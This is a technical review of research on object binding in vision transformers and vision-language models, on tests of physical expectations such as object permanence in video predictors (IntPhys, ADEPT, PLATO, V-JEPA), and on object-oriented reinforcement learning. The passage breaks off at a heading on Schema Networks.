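A vision transformer represents a red ball that covers 20 patches with 20 embeddings and has no single vector for the ball. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) reason that any grouping must therefore be a relation between patches, which they call IsSameObject. Attention is a natural place for this relation because it compares patches in pairs and is the only step that moves information between them. Position also matters because the network can distinguish identical-looking patches, such as matching patches on two identical cars, only by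 their position codes.

### The IsSameObject probe

Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Their best probe has the form

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where x and y are the two embeddings, W is a learned symmetric matrix, b is a learned number and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies entries of x by entries of y.

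A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the scores, can't tell whether two patches belong to the same object even in a simple case. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 1 for patches of a ball and −1 for patches of a box. Pairs from the same object add up to 2 or −2, and mixed pairs add up to 0, so no single cut-off separates them. Multiplying the two embeddings does separate them, because the product is 1 for every same-object pair and −1 for every mixed pair.

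The table shows the best accuracy at any layer for four large vision transformers. Always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs come from different objects. A rule that applies a single threshold to the distance between two patches scores 77.2%.

| Network | Training task | Accuracy of the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Produce matching features for different views of one photograph | 90.2 |
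| ImageNet classifier | Name the main object | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Match photographs to captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding through particular training tasks. If the transformer's structure alone produced binding, MAE should show it about as clearly as DINOv2. They suggest that DINOv2's training objective biases it toward objects because different views of one photograph often contain the same object, which rewards features that stay with the object. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, since the networks also learned from different collections of images.

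The probe's results also changed from layer to layer. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it separated the individual cars, and in the later ones it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. Information about position became harder to extract near the top of the network.

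Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, identified one cue that contributes to the signal. Their probes worked better when the parts of an object formed a continuous contour, even after controlling for the patches' proximity and similarity. Infants begin to use alignment later than they begin to use common motion, which a single photograph doesn't contain.

### Present is not the same as used

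A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information in a form that the probe can extract. An unsuccessful one is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in another form. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make this precise. They define the binding information in a representation Z as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O lists which objects are present, H(O) is the uncertainty about that list before one looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate the remaining uncertainty from the probe's average error, which can be larger than H(O | Z) but never smaller. The estimate of binding information is therefore a lower bound.

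They applied this to images that each contained 18 of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which ones were present. Their best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from DINOv2-Large's summary token, a single vector for the whole image. A probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patches. The summary token probably doesn't contain much more than the probe found, since a far smaller probe recovered almost as much. This fits the poor results of single-vector representations in question answering.

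Huang and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure shows that DINOv2 uses the information. A network can carry information that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect.

At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues took the part of each embedding that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then trained new output layers to outline individual objects. The average overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead used the true outlines to average this part across each object's patches, the overlap rose to 37.0%.

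This part of the embedding matters, but possibly for reasons other than binding. Shuffling it also scrambles any other information stored there, and an equally large shuffle of an unrelated part might do similar damage. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### The spatial horizon

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without linking distant parts of an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how much this matters, using the same kind of probe on DINOv2 and DINOv3. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so guessing would be right half the time.

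On pairs from the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. Distance explains most of this drop. When Singal compared patches at a fixed separation, the size of the object made little difference. The probability that the probe links two patches of one object is roughly

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how quickly it fades and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The fading part therefore drops to 37% of its initial value at 5.5 patches and to 5% at 16.5. Singal calls this limited range the spatial horizon of binding.

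The fading is expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features anyway. Singal puts more weight on the floor and argues that it reflects class. On this view, the probe still links a zebra's head to its distant hindquarters partly because both look like zebra, which would also lead it to link them to a second zebra. Consistent with this, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or for object size barely changed the gap. A simple measure of feature similarity showed a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3.

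The link between the floor and class is still indirect, because the floor comes from pairs within one object and the class gap from pairs in different objects. The two rose and fell roughly together across layers, but Singal measured only four layers in each network, and in DINOv2 they peaked at different layers.

The exact horizon also depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across three kinds of probe, so Singal attributes only the existence of the decay to the network. CLIP showed a similar pattern, but the signal in MAE was too close to chance for any decay to be measurable.

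After matching objects for size, Singal found that occlusion made no difference to whether the probe linked an object's visible patches. Huang and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover which colours and shapes went together, and found that DINOv2's binding information fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as a lower camera angle made objects overlap more. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things, and occlusion can hide the evidence for these pairings of colour and shape.

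### Attention addresses

Probes trained on ordinary pairs of patches can usually tell whether both belong to the same object by using class and distance. To remove both cues, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, compared two patches of one zebra with patches of two different zebras in the same photograph, separated by the same distance in the same direction. They tested whether the network's own comparisons distinguished the individuals, without training a probe.

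The table shows AUC scores for five base-size networks on COCO. AUC is the probability that a random pair from one individual scores higher than a random pair from two different individuals, so 0.5 is chance. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that run in parallel. The researchers chose the best layer or head using a separate set of 102 photographs.

| Network | Similarity of embeddings | Similarity of values | Attention between the patches |
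|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

Attention separates individuals better than the embeddings or the values do, although the values at the same heads are better at distinguishing categories. At a single head, the patches of two zebras can therefore get information from different places, even though that information mostly identifies them as zebras.

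Patches of one individual also tend to get their information from the same region, even when they don't attend to each other. Sabri and colleagues summarise this region by its average position, which they call the attention address:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the row and column of patch *j*, and the attention to all the image patches adds up to 1. If a patch gives three quarters of its attention to column 2 and one quarter to column 6, the column of its address is 3. In photographs of several people, these two coordinates were enough to tell whether two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person, with an AUC of 0.935. The similarity of the embeddings gave 0.651.

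The researchers then pasted identical copies of a zebra onto a background, so that they could not be told apart by appearance. In all nine combinations of zebra and background, each copy had its own address. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 1.0.

To find out how a query selects a region, they averaged the keys at each position over many images. A quadratic function of row r and column c explained 91% of the variation in these averages. A query's match with the positional part of the keys therefore has the form

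F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

The query determines the five coefficients, which Sabri and colleagues call its spatial request. The squared terms allow the match to peak over one region, such as one of the zebras.

They tested whether the request controls attention in 215 photographs of people. For a patch on person A, they changed the query at one DINOv2 head just enough to give it the request of a patch on person B. Attention to B minus attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Changes of the same size that left the request alone had almost no effect (−0.49), which makes this result more convincing than the shuffling experiment. The swap also reversed the sign of the difference in six of the seven other base-size networks. But two later DINOv2 heads that also separate individuals still attended more to person A, so the edit redirects one head without changing which person the rest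 of the network assigns the patch to.

Clustering patches by their requests separated objects better than two alternatives in 1,587 COCO photographs that contained at least two objects of one class. Its FG-ARI was .615, compared with .289 for the same clustering of DINOv2's final-layer features and .356 for SPOT, a slot model trained on COCO. This comparison favours requests, because the photographs all contain repeated objects and FG-ARI ignores the background. SPOT also uses features from the original DINO, and request clustering scored only .398 when applied to the original DINO. On all 5,000 COCO validation photographs, SPOT's masks fit individual objects better, with an mBO of .349 compared with .300 for request clustering.

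### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars in DINOv2's later layers, and Singal's probe often confused objects of the same class. Yet attention in layer 10 of 12 distinguished identical zebras. The probes' training pairs probably explain much of the difference. When Sabri and colleagues reconstructed Li and colleagues' procedure, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same class, so a probe can do well on them without learning to tell such objects apart.

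Before scaling, a head's score for two patches with embeddings x and y is xᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)y, where W_Q and W_K are the maps that produce queries and keys. This score is quadratic in the embeddings, like the probe, so the probe's form was not the obstacle. The embeddings must contain the information that separates individuals, because the head computes its queries and keys from them, but comparing whole embeddings mostly misses it.

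The spatial horizon may also partly reflect what the probes learned. All three of Singal's probes were trained on the same kind of pairs, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The matched pairs make the distances equal for the same and different individuals, but their result is an average over all distances. It can't show whether the separation weakens between distant patches, so it doesn't refute the horizon.

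The results for MAE are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion. Both probe studies found little binding in MAE, but its attention separates individuals as well as DINOv3's does. Clustering its requests gives an FG-ARI of 0.617, compared with 0.177 for its final features. Training a network to fill in hidden patches therefore seems to be enough for it to learn to separate individuals, though its embeddings don't show this clearly. An untrained network provides better evidence that learning is necessary, because its requests separated individuals barely better than chance (AUCs of 0.517 and 0.537 on two sets of photographs).

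### Binding in vision-language models

A vision-language model connects a vision network to a language model and can answer questions about images, so researchers can test whether binding affects its answers. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 tests from the psychology of attention. The models always found a green circle among red ones, however many there were. But when they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more objects were added. Counting became unreliable above about five objects, and was worst when all the objects looked alike.

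The models also made errors like people's illusory conjunctions, in which features of different objects are wrongly combined. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can report a yellow X. The models made more mistakes when describing scenes with more sets of objects like this. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of problems when six objects shared one image, and in every problem when the objects were split into pairs, each with its own image.

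Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors are evidence of a compositional code, in which different objects share the same representation of a feature such as "green". A model with a separate code for every combination of features would not mix them up in this way. They expect that training the existing models on more scenes with several objects could reduce the errors but make the models generalise less well. They instead favour adding slots or a way to process objects one at a time.

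Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, looked for the mechanism behind successful binding in seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. The models had to complete a description that left out one object, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". To find the heads involved, the researchers copied a head's output from a run on an altered image and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found three stages:

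1. Some heads match each object in the text to the image and retrieve an index of its position, which the researchers call a position ID.
2. Other heads select the position ID of the object that the text has not mentioned.
3. A third group uses that ID to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

A position ID is like a pointer in a computer program, because it indicates where an object is without describing it. In the Qwen models, the IDs depend mainly on objects' positions relative to one another rather than their absolute positions in the image.

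Assouel and colleagues then replaced one position ID with another in realistic images of two animals. The models named the colour of the other animal more than 79% of the time, whichever of the three groups of heads the researchers edited. That figure is for the edit strength and number of heads that worked best. The result is still the most direct evidence here that a network uses what researchers found inside it, because the edit changed the model's answer and not just the attention of one head. IDs taken from the description task also improved five models' answers to questions about which object was above, below or beside another.

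Position IDs were less distinct when objects shared features, which is also when models make more binding errors. In the first version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) tested whether the less distinct IDs cause the errors in Qwen2-VL. With 16 objects, the model was right 79% of the time if they differed clearly and 59% if they shared colours and shapes. Replacing its activations at the end of the text with an average from the easier scenes in which the missing object was in the same place raised accuracy on the harder scenes to 70%. This replacement supplies the correct position, so the gain shows that the later stages can work when they receive a clear ID. It doesn't explain why the IDs become unclear, and it leaves about half of the lost accuracy unexplained.

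*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces these signals mainly to the vision network, with a secondary contribution from the language model. It also reports that amplifying the signals corrects binding failures in natural images.

It is unclear how far position IDs result from training rather than from the architecture. Assouel and colleagues point out that the architecture does not specify the three groups of heads or which patches belong to the same object. But transformers have position codes and separate queries, keys and values, which may make pointers easy to learn.

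Newer models do much better on at least some of these tests. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 counted one to four black Ts among black Ls. Claude gave the exact number in 96.7% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, and neither showed any sign of missing more Ts in crowded displays. However, both generated more reasoning tokens (pieces of intermediate text) as the displays became more crowded. On the most crowded displays, GPT-5.5 used over a thousand per trial, about ten times as many as Claude.

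The test is easier than the earlier ones in some respects, since it has at most four targets and no colours to combine with shapes. The rise in reasoning tokens resembles the extra time people take to search a crowded display, and would be consistent with the models checking objects one by one. But the number of tokens is not enough to determine whether they do this, or whether they use anything like position IDs. Testing this would require the same kind of edits inside the models, whose weights are not public.

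## Testing networks for physical expectations

Still images can't show whether a network keeps track of an object that goes out of sight. To test this, researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method to networks. Instead of measuring looking time, they measure how far a network's predictions are from what happens in a possible video and in a matched impossible one. They call this prediction error the network's surprise.

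### Turning prediction error into a score

*IntPhys* (2018), a benchmark by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, groups computer-generated videos into matched sets. For example, a ball either rolls behind a screen or doesn't, and the screen later drops to show either a ball or nothing. The two combinations in which the ending matches the beginning are possible, and the other two are impossible. Every beginning and every ending appears in both a possible and an impossible video, so a network can't tell whether a video is possible from either half alone.

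Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, score a network by its relative accuracy. For a matched group of *m* impossible videos x⁺ and *n* possible videos x⁻, this is

A = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[c(xᵢ⁺) > c(xⱼ⁻)]

Here c is the network's surprise, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the impossible videos have surprise scores of 5 and 3, and the possible ones 4 and 2. The impossible video has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the relative accuracy is 0.75, where chance is 0.5. IntPhys has a more lenient measure that compares only the totals for each set. The impossible videos total 8 and the possible ones 6, so this set would count as fully correct.

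IntPhys also has an absolute measure, which compares videos from different scenes. This is harder because a cluttered scene can produce large errors even when nothing impossible happens.

The first networks tested on IntPhys did poorly. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), their error rate on object permanence was 0.33 at best when the impossible event happened in plain sight. When it happened behind a screen, the error rate was 0.5, the same as guessing.

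### ADEPT

Smith and colleagues built ADEPT, a system with both objects and physics in its design. One network outlines the objects in each frame, and another estimates their size, position, velocity and rotation. ADEPT treats every object as either a thin box, which is usually a screen, or an ellipsoid. This loses the object's exact shape but lets the system handle shapes that were not in its training data.

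A physics engine then simulates where the objects will go next. ADEPT runs many slightly different simulations and gives more weight to those that match each new frame, so it can keep simulating an object behind a screen. Its surprise at time *t* is

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is large when the simulations made the new frame improbable. The engine also allows objects to appear, disappear or change speed for no reason, with very low probability. Without this, no simulation could match the scene after an impossible event.

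Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos of eight scenarios from infant research. Its average relative accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.63 for three networks without object records, and it was the only system above chance in every scenario. When an object vanished behind a screen, ADEPT scored 0.83 and the others 0.50 to 0.52. One of the other networks scored slightly higher than ADEPT when a rotating screen passed through an object, though the difference was within the margin of error.

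ADEPT's mistakes come from its approximations. In one scenario, a ball passes through a wall while hidden. ADEPT sometimes located the ball correctly on the far side but treated the mismatch with its prediction as a small measurement error, because it compared the two positions only by distance and didn't account for the wall between them.

In *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2020), adults rated the impossible version as more surprising in all 64 sets of videos. One video is based on the infant experiment in which nothing crosses the gap between two screens, but here the screens drop at the end to show only one object. Most people pressed a key to signal surprise only at the end, as if they had expected two objects and one had vanished. Yet when another group explained the same video, 71% said that an object had teleported. A total surprise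 score therefore can't show which expectation an event violated.

### PLATO

In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO, which learns physics from video, unlike ADEPT, whose designers wrote its physics. PLATO is given masks of the true objects in each video, so it doesn't have to learn to find them. One network uses the masks to cut out each object and compress it into a code of 16 numbers, with up to eight codes per frame. A second network, with a separate memory for each object, computes how the objects affect one another and predicts their codes in the next frame.

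The researchers trained PLATO on 300,000 simulated videos in which blocks and balls roll, fall, collide and go into containers. They then tested it on five physical concepts, using 5,000 matched sets of physically possible and impossible videos for each. They made the impossible videos by splicing together parts of the possible ones, so both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of successive frames. A network could do well only by using information from before the previous frame.

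For comparison, they built a matched model that stores the whole scene in one code of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight codes. Its prediction network had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The table shows the percentage of sets in which the impossible videos produced the larger error, averaged over five training runs.

| Concept | PLATO | One code for the scene |
|---|---|---|
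| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | 89.1 | 71 |
| Persistence: objects don't vanish | 67.8 | 51 |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 71.9 | 50 |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 65.6 | 49.3 |
| Directional inertia: objects change direction only as inertia allows | 72.7 | 69 |

PLATO outscored the single-code model by 16 to 22 points on four concepts. On inertia the difference was too small to mean much, because the single-code model's results varied by about 20 points between runs. Without further training, PLATO also scored 76.5% to 97% on three of ADEPT's scenarios.

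PLATO still scored about 75% on average when trained on a smaller set of 50,000 videos. Piloto and colleagues equate this set with 28 hours of visual experience, or about two seconds per video. But their estimate of 52 days for the full set implies 15 seconds per video, which would make the smaller set almost nine days long.

The masks make these results hard to interpret. They specify which pixels form each object and keep each object in the same position in the list throughout the video. When a ball comes out from behind a screen, PLATO doesn't have to work out that it is the same ball that went in. By supplying the masks, Piloto and colleagues solved what Greff and colleagues call segregation, and much of the problem of identity, before training began. The single-code model had nowhere to store this information, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having several codes from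 the benefit of the masks.

The masks alone aren't enough, since PLATO's prediction errors were no higher for impossible events than for possible ones before its prediction network was trained. Piloto and colleagues suggest that object codes constrain a network in a way that helps it generalise to events unlike those in training. In preliminary experiments with training videos closer to the tests, the gap between models with and without object codes was much smaller.

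### V-JEPA: prediction without slots

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network that receives neither masks nor slots. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts features instead of pixels, which lets it ignore unpredictable detail. An encoder f computes features of the visible part, a predictor p uses them to predict the features of the hidden part, and training reduces

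‖p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part)‖₁

where g is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. To measure surprise, the researchers gave V-JEPA the first few frames of a clip and calculated the same difference for the frames that followed.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models were prompted to choose the impossible video from each pair.

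The kind of video V-JEPA trained on mattered more than the amount. Its best single source was a collection of tutorial videos totaling about 15 years, but it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when trained on only 128 hours of them. Training always processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours roughly 2,000 times, which is not the same as learning from 128 hours of experience. When V-JEPA trained only on short clips of people handling objects, from a collection designed to teach fine-grained motion, it scored near chance.

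V-JEPA did much better on tests of permanence, continuity and constant shape than on tests of interactions between objects. A smaller version did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. The InfLevel tests are partly unfair to it because they require the network to remember an earlier clip showing, for example, whether a container has a bottom.

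Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. If the scores measure such understanding, the result counts against the claim that a learner must start with built-in knowledge of objects. The result does not show how infants acquire this understanding, because the network was trained on the same 128 hours of video 2,000 times, and infants do not learn from repetition on that scale.

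The scores also depend on very small differences. In the permanence test, V-JEPA's average prediction error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller gap than the usual variation from scene to scene. The error is still higher for the impossible video in nearly every pair because IntPhys matches its videos pixel by pixel. On single videos from the larger private test set, the network's error rate on permanence was 19% using the largest surprise in each video and 38% using the average.

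### IntPhys 2

By 2025, IntPhys was too easy for the best predictors, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *IntPhys 2*. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and show detailed, realistic scenes with shadows and varied backgrounds. An object may go out of sight because something blocks it or the camera turns away, and it stays hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

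| | Predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

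Except on the held-out set, each model's score is the best of several runs with different settings, so the true gap between models and people is probably slightly larger. People scored at least 94% on permanence, continuity and solidity, whether or not the camera moved. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera but only 46% on solidity with a fixed one. Bordes and colleagues warn that results for such small groups of videos are unreliable.

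On the older benchmark, IntPhys, V-JEPA by contrast did better than people. On the private test set, people made errors on 12.5% of permanence pairs and 30% of continuity pairs, while V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 0.3% of either. The two studies of people used different procedures, which may explain some of the reversal. But a network that outperforms people in simple scenes and performs near chance in realistic ones is probably not solving the task as people do.

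The Cosmos result also weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that prediction in an abstract feature space was the key to V-JEPA's success. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because its compressed code is designed to reconstruct the video, but it still scored 85.4% on IntPhys.

The language models in the table are several generations old, and newer ones may do much better, as they did in the test of counting letters. In September 2026, however, a benchmark for generated video still used human judges because multimodal models were considered too unreliable at this kind of physics.

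### What a predictor keeps of a hidden object

A high IntPhys score shows that an impossible video produces a larger error, but not why. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) directly examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts where a hidden object should be. They drew a ball moving across a textured background, withheld the strip containing its path from the network, and had the predictor fill in the strip's features. They then recorded whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's features for a complete video in which the ball continued or for one in which it vanished.

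For the version that scored highest on IntPhys, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was 0%. When the ball was stationary, the figure averaged 41%, but copying the last visible features would have scored 97% to 98%. When a moving box closed over the ball, the figure was 5% after half a second and almost zero later.

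The encoder's features contained information about whether a ball was inside the closed box, but the predictor mostly failed to use it to fill in the ball. A probe trained on those features was correct at least 91% of the time, for as long as 3.5 seconds. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's output after half a second, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes. A faint trace of the ball remained in the output, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison.

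This result depends partly on how much of the frame is visible. When the researchers also hid a random 90% of the surroundings, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the same version kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it. When most of the frame is visible, the predictor seems to fill a gap using the area immediately around it instead of earlier frames.

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor further on simple synthetic scenes and measured its IntPhys score again, this time with two frames of context.

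| Further training | IntPhys score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| Balls that go into boxes, which later open | 93.3 |
| Moving objects, no boxes | 94.3 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 |
| Every object jumps to a random place in every frame | 88.7 |

For these networks, the IntPhys benchmark score is a poor guide to whether the predictor continues to represent a hidden object. After training with boxes, the predictor still represented a boxed ball in every scene, but training without boxes raised the IntPhys score just as much, and even training on a world in which nothing stays in place improved it. A model trained on videos of hands closing over a coin learned to distinguish hands that still held the coin from those that didn't, yet its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

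This experiment did not include the original V-JEPA, which scored 98%, so that model may keep track of hidden objects better. But Garrido and colleagues had found that V-JEPA did best when it saw only two frames and predicted the next 14, and they suspected that it might struggle with an object that appeared early in the context and was then hidden.

Cosmos, which predicts video strictly forward in time, showed a similar split. When a stationary box opened one or two seconds later, it favoured the ball still being inside. When the box had moved, its predictions showed no sign that the ball had moved with it. Neither network had learned from natural video that a ball moves with its container, which is a basic consequence of solidity.

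### Objects in generated videos

A video generator draws what happens next, so people can see its mistakes. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes generated videos in which objects vanish behind a screen and come out in impossible positions, or pass through solid barriers. The paper introduces 150 kinds of animated scene to test for such failures. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the generator has to show the right object in each box when they open.

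Researchers compared 14 video generators on 300 scenes. Twenty people chose the better of two videos without knowing which model had made them. The researchers also trained their own model, PWM-WROP, on 1.5 million clips. It came first among the four models that continue a given video, and third overall, with a rating of 1,679.5 on the Elo scale used in chess. Two commercial systems tied for first at 1,723.6. This difference implies that people would prefer PWM-WROP to either system about 44% of the time, even though its videos had a much lower resolution.

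Training on such scenes evidently helps, but the training clips came from the same 150 kinds of scene as the test, so the ranking doesn't show whether PWM-WROP would keep track of objects in unfamiliar events. Elo ratings also measure only which generators people prefer relative to others, so they don't show how often the best one makes a ball disappear.

### Comparing the two approaches

The evidence for built-in objects comes from simple scenes. PLATO's videos were 64 by 64 pixels and showed only blocks and balls, and PLATO needed object masks during both training and testing. V-JEPA used no object masks and was not trained on videos like those in the tests. But it trained on far more video than PLATO, and its designers could choose the best number of context frames for each property.

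ADEPT and V-JEPA were both evaluated on IntPhys's permanence test, though possibly on different parts of it. ADEPT scored 73% after retraining on IntPhys videos, while V-JEPA scored over 99% on the private test set without such retraining. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) describes another system that used object masks, which had an error rate of 12% on permanence and 41% on continuity. On IntPhys, systems designed around objects have therefore done worse than V-JEPA, a general predictor. These results are weak evidence about the value of slots, because V-JEPA also had a much larger network and more training. A fairer test would compare two predictors that differ only in whether they use slots, both trained on the same natural videos without masks.

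Passing a test also supports different conclusions for the two kinds of system. ADEPT keeps an explicit record of each hidden object, so researchers can see that the record caused its surprise. A general predictor's surprise could arise just because the impossible video is statistically unusual. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trained probes on a network's activations to separate IntPhys's possible and impossible videos, and found that two or three directions carried most of the signal. A signal that simple can mark a video as odd without recording which object is missing or where it should be.

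A network may still learn to keep representing hidden objects without slots. Xie and Alanwar continued V-JEPA 2's training on natural videos for 16,000 steps, with the same kind of masks as before, and it then kept representing a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. They don't know which change in the training was responsible. However, after one second the same networks still lost a stationary ball in most scenes, even though keeping it required no prediction of motion.

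## Agents that act on objects

An agent has to predict what will happen and choose what to do, and representing the world as objects could make both easier. Long before neural networks could find objects in pixels, researchers built agents that reasoned about a list of objects they were given.

### Learning rules about objects

*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) adapts the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the object-oriented version, every object belongs to a class, every class has a list of attributes, and the state consists of all the objects' attribute values.

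The main test was Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The smaller grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls. The designers supply relations, such as whether a wall touches the taxi to the north. The agent has to learn rules that connect these relations and its actions to effects. For example, the action North adds 1 to the taxi's *y* coordinate unless a wall touches the taxi to the north. The rule applies to all walls, so the agent doesn't have to relearn it for each one.

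The learning algorithm, DOORMAX, records each situation as a string of seven digits. The first four show whether there is a wall to the north, south, east and west, and the others show whether the taxi is at the passenger, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is inside. Suppose the taxi is carrying the passenger and has walls to the north and west, which gives 1001001. It moves east, from *x* = 2 to *x* = 3. The wall to the west is now gone, giving 1000001, and the taxi moves east again, to *x* = 4. DOORMAX combines the two situations and puts a star where they differ:

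1001001 ⊕ 1000001 = 100*001

The star means a wall to the west does not affect moving east. DOORMAX also compares possible descriptions of the effect. "Add 1 to *x*" fits both moves, but "set *x* to 3" fits only one.

A digit can turn into a star only once for each effect. With *n* digits and at most *k* possible effects, DOORMAX therefore needs at most *nk* + *k* + 1 corrections to learn one type of effect of one action on one attribute. The size of the grid doesn't appear in this bound, but the bound doesn't cover failed actions, which change nothing.

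Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, which describes the state with separate variables, such as the taxi's two coordinates. Factored Rmax starts with a diagram of which variables affect which. The table shows the average number of steps each algorithm needed before it could act optimally from six test positions.

| Algorithm | 5 × 5 grid (500 states) | 10 × 10 grid (7,200 states) | Increase |
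|---|---|---|---|
| Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.9 times |
| DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.6 times |

Factored Rmax had to learn the effect of each wall as an exception at a particular location. DOORMAX needed little extra experience on the larger grid because its rules already covered the new walls. But its computing time per step rose from 14 to 294 milliseconds, almost as high as Factored Rmax's 307.

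Diuk and colleagues also used DOORMAX on the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall, where a simple program identified objects by their colours. After 494 actions, DOORMAX had learned enough to cross the screen in 94, the fewest possible. But they had to define extra diagonal relations to handle ladders, and the algorithm works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Marom and Rosman (2018) point out in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that the framework can learn only some kinds of task efficiently. Their version can learn more kinds efficiently, and it transferred the rules it had learned to new tasks in Taxi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without further training.

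### Schema Networks and altered Breakout

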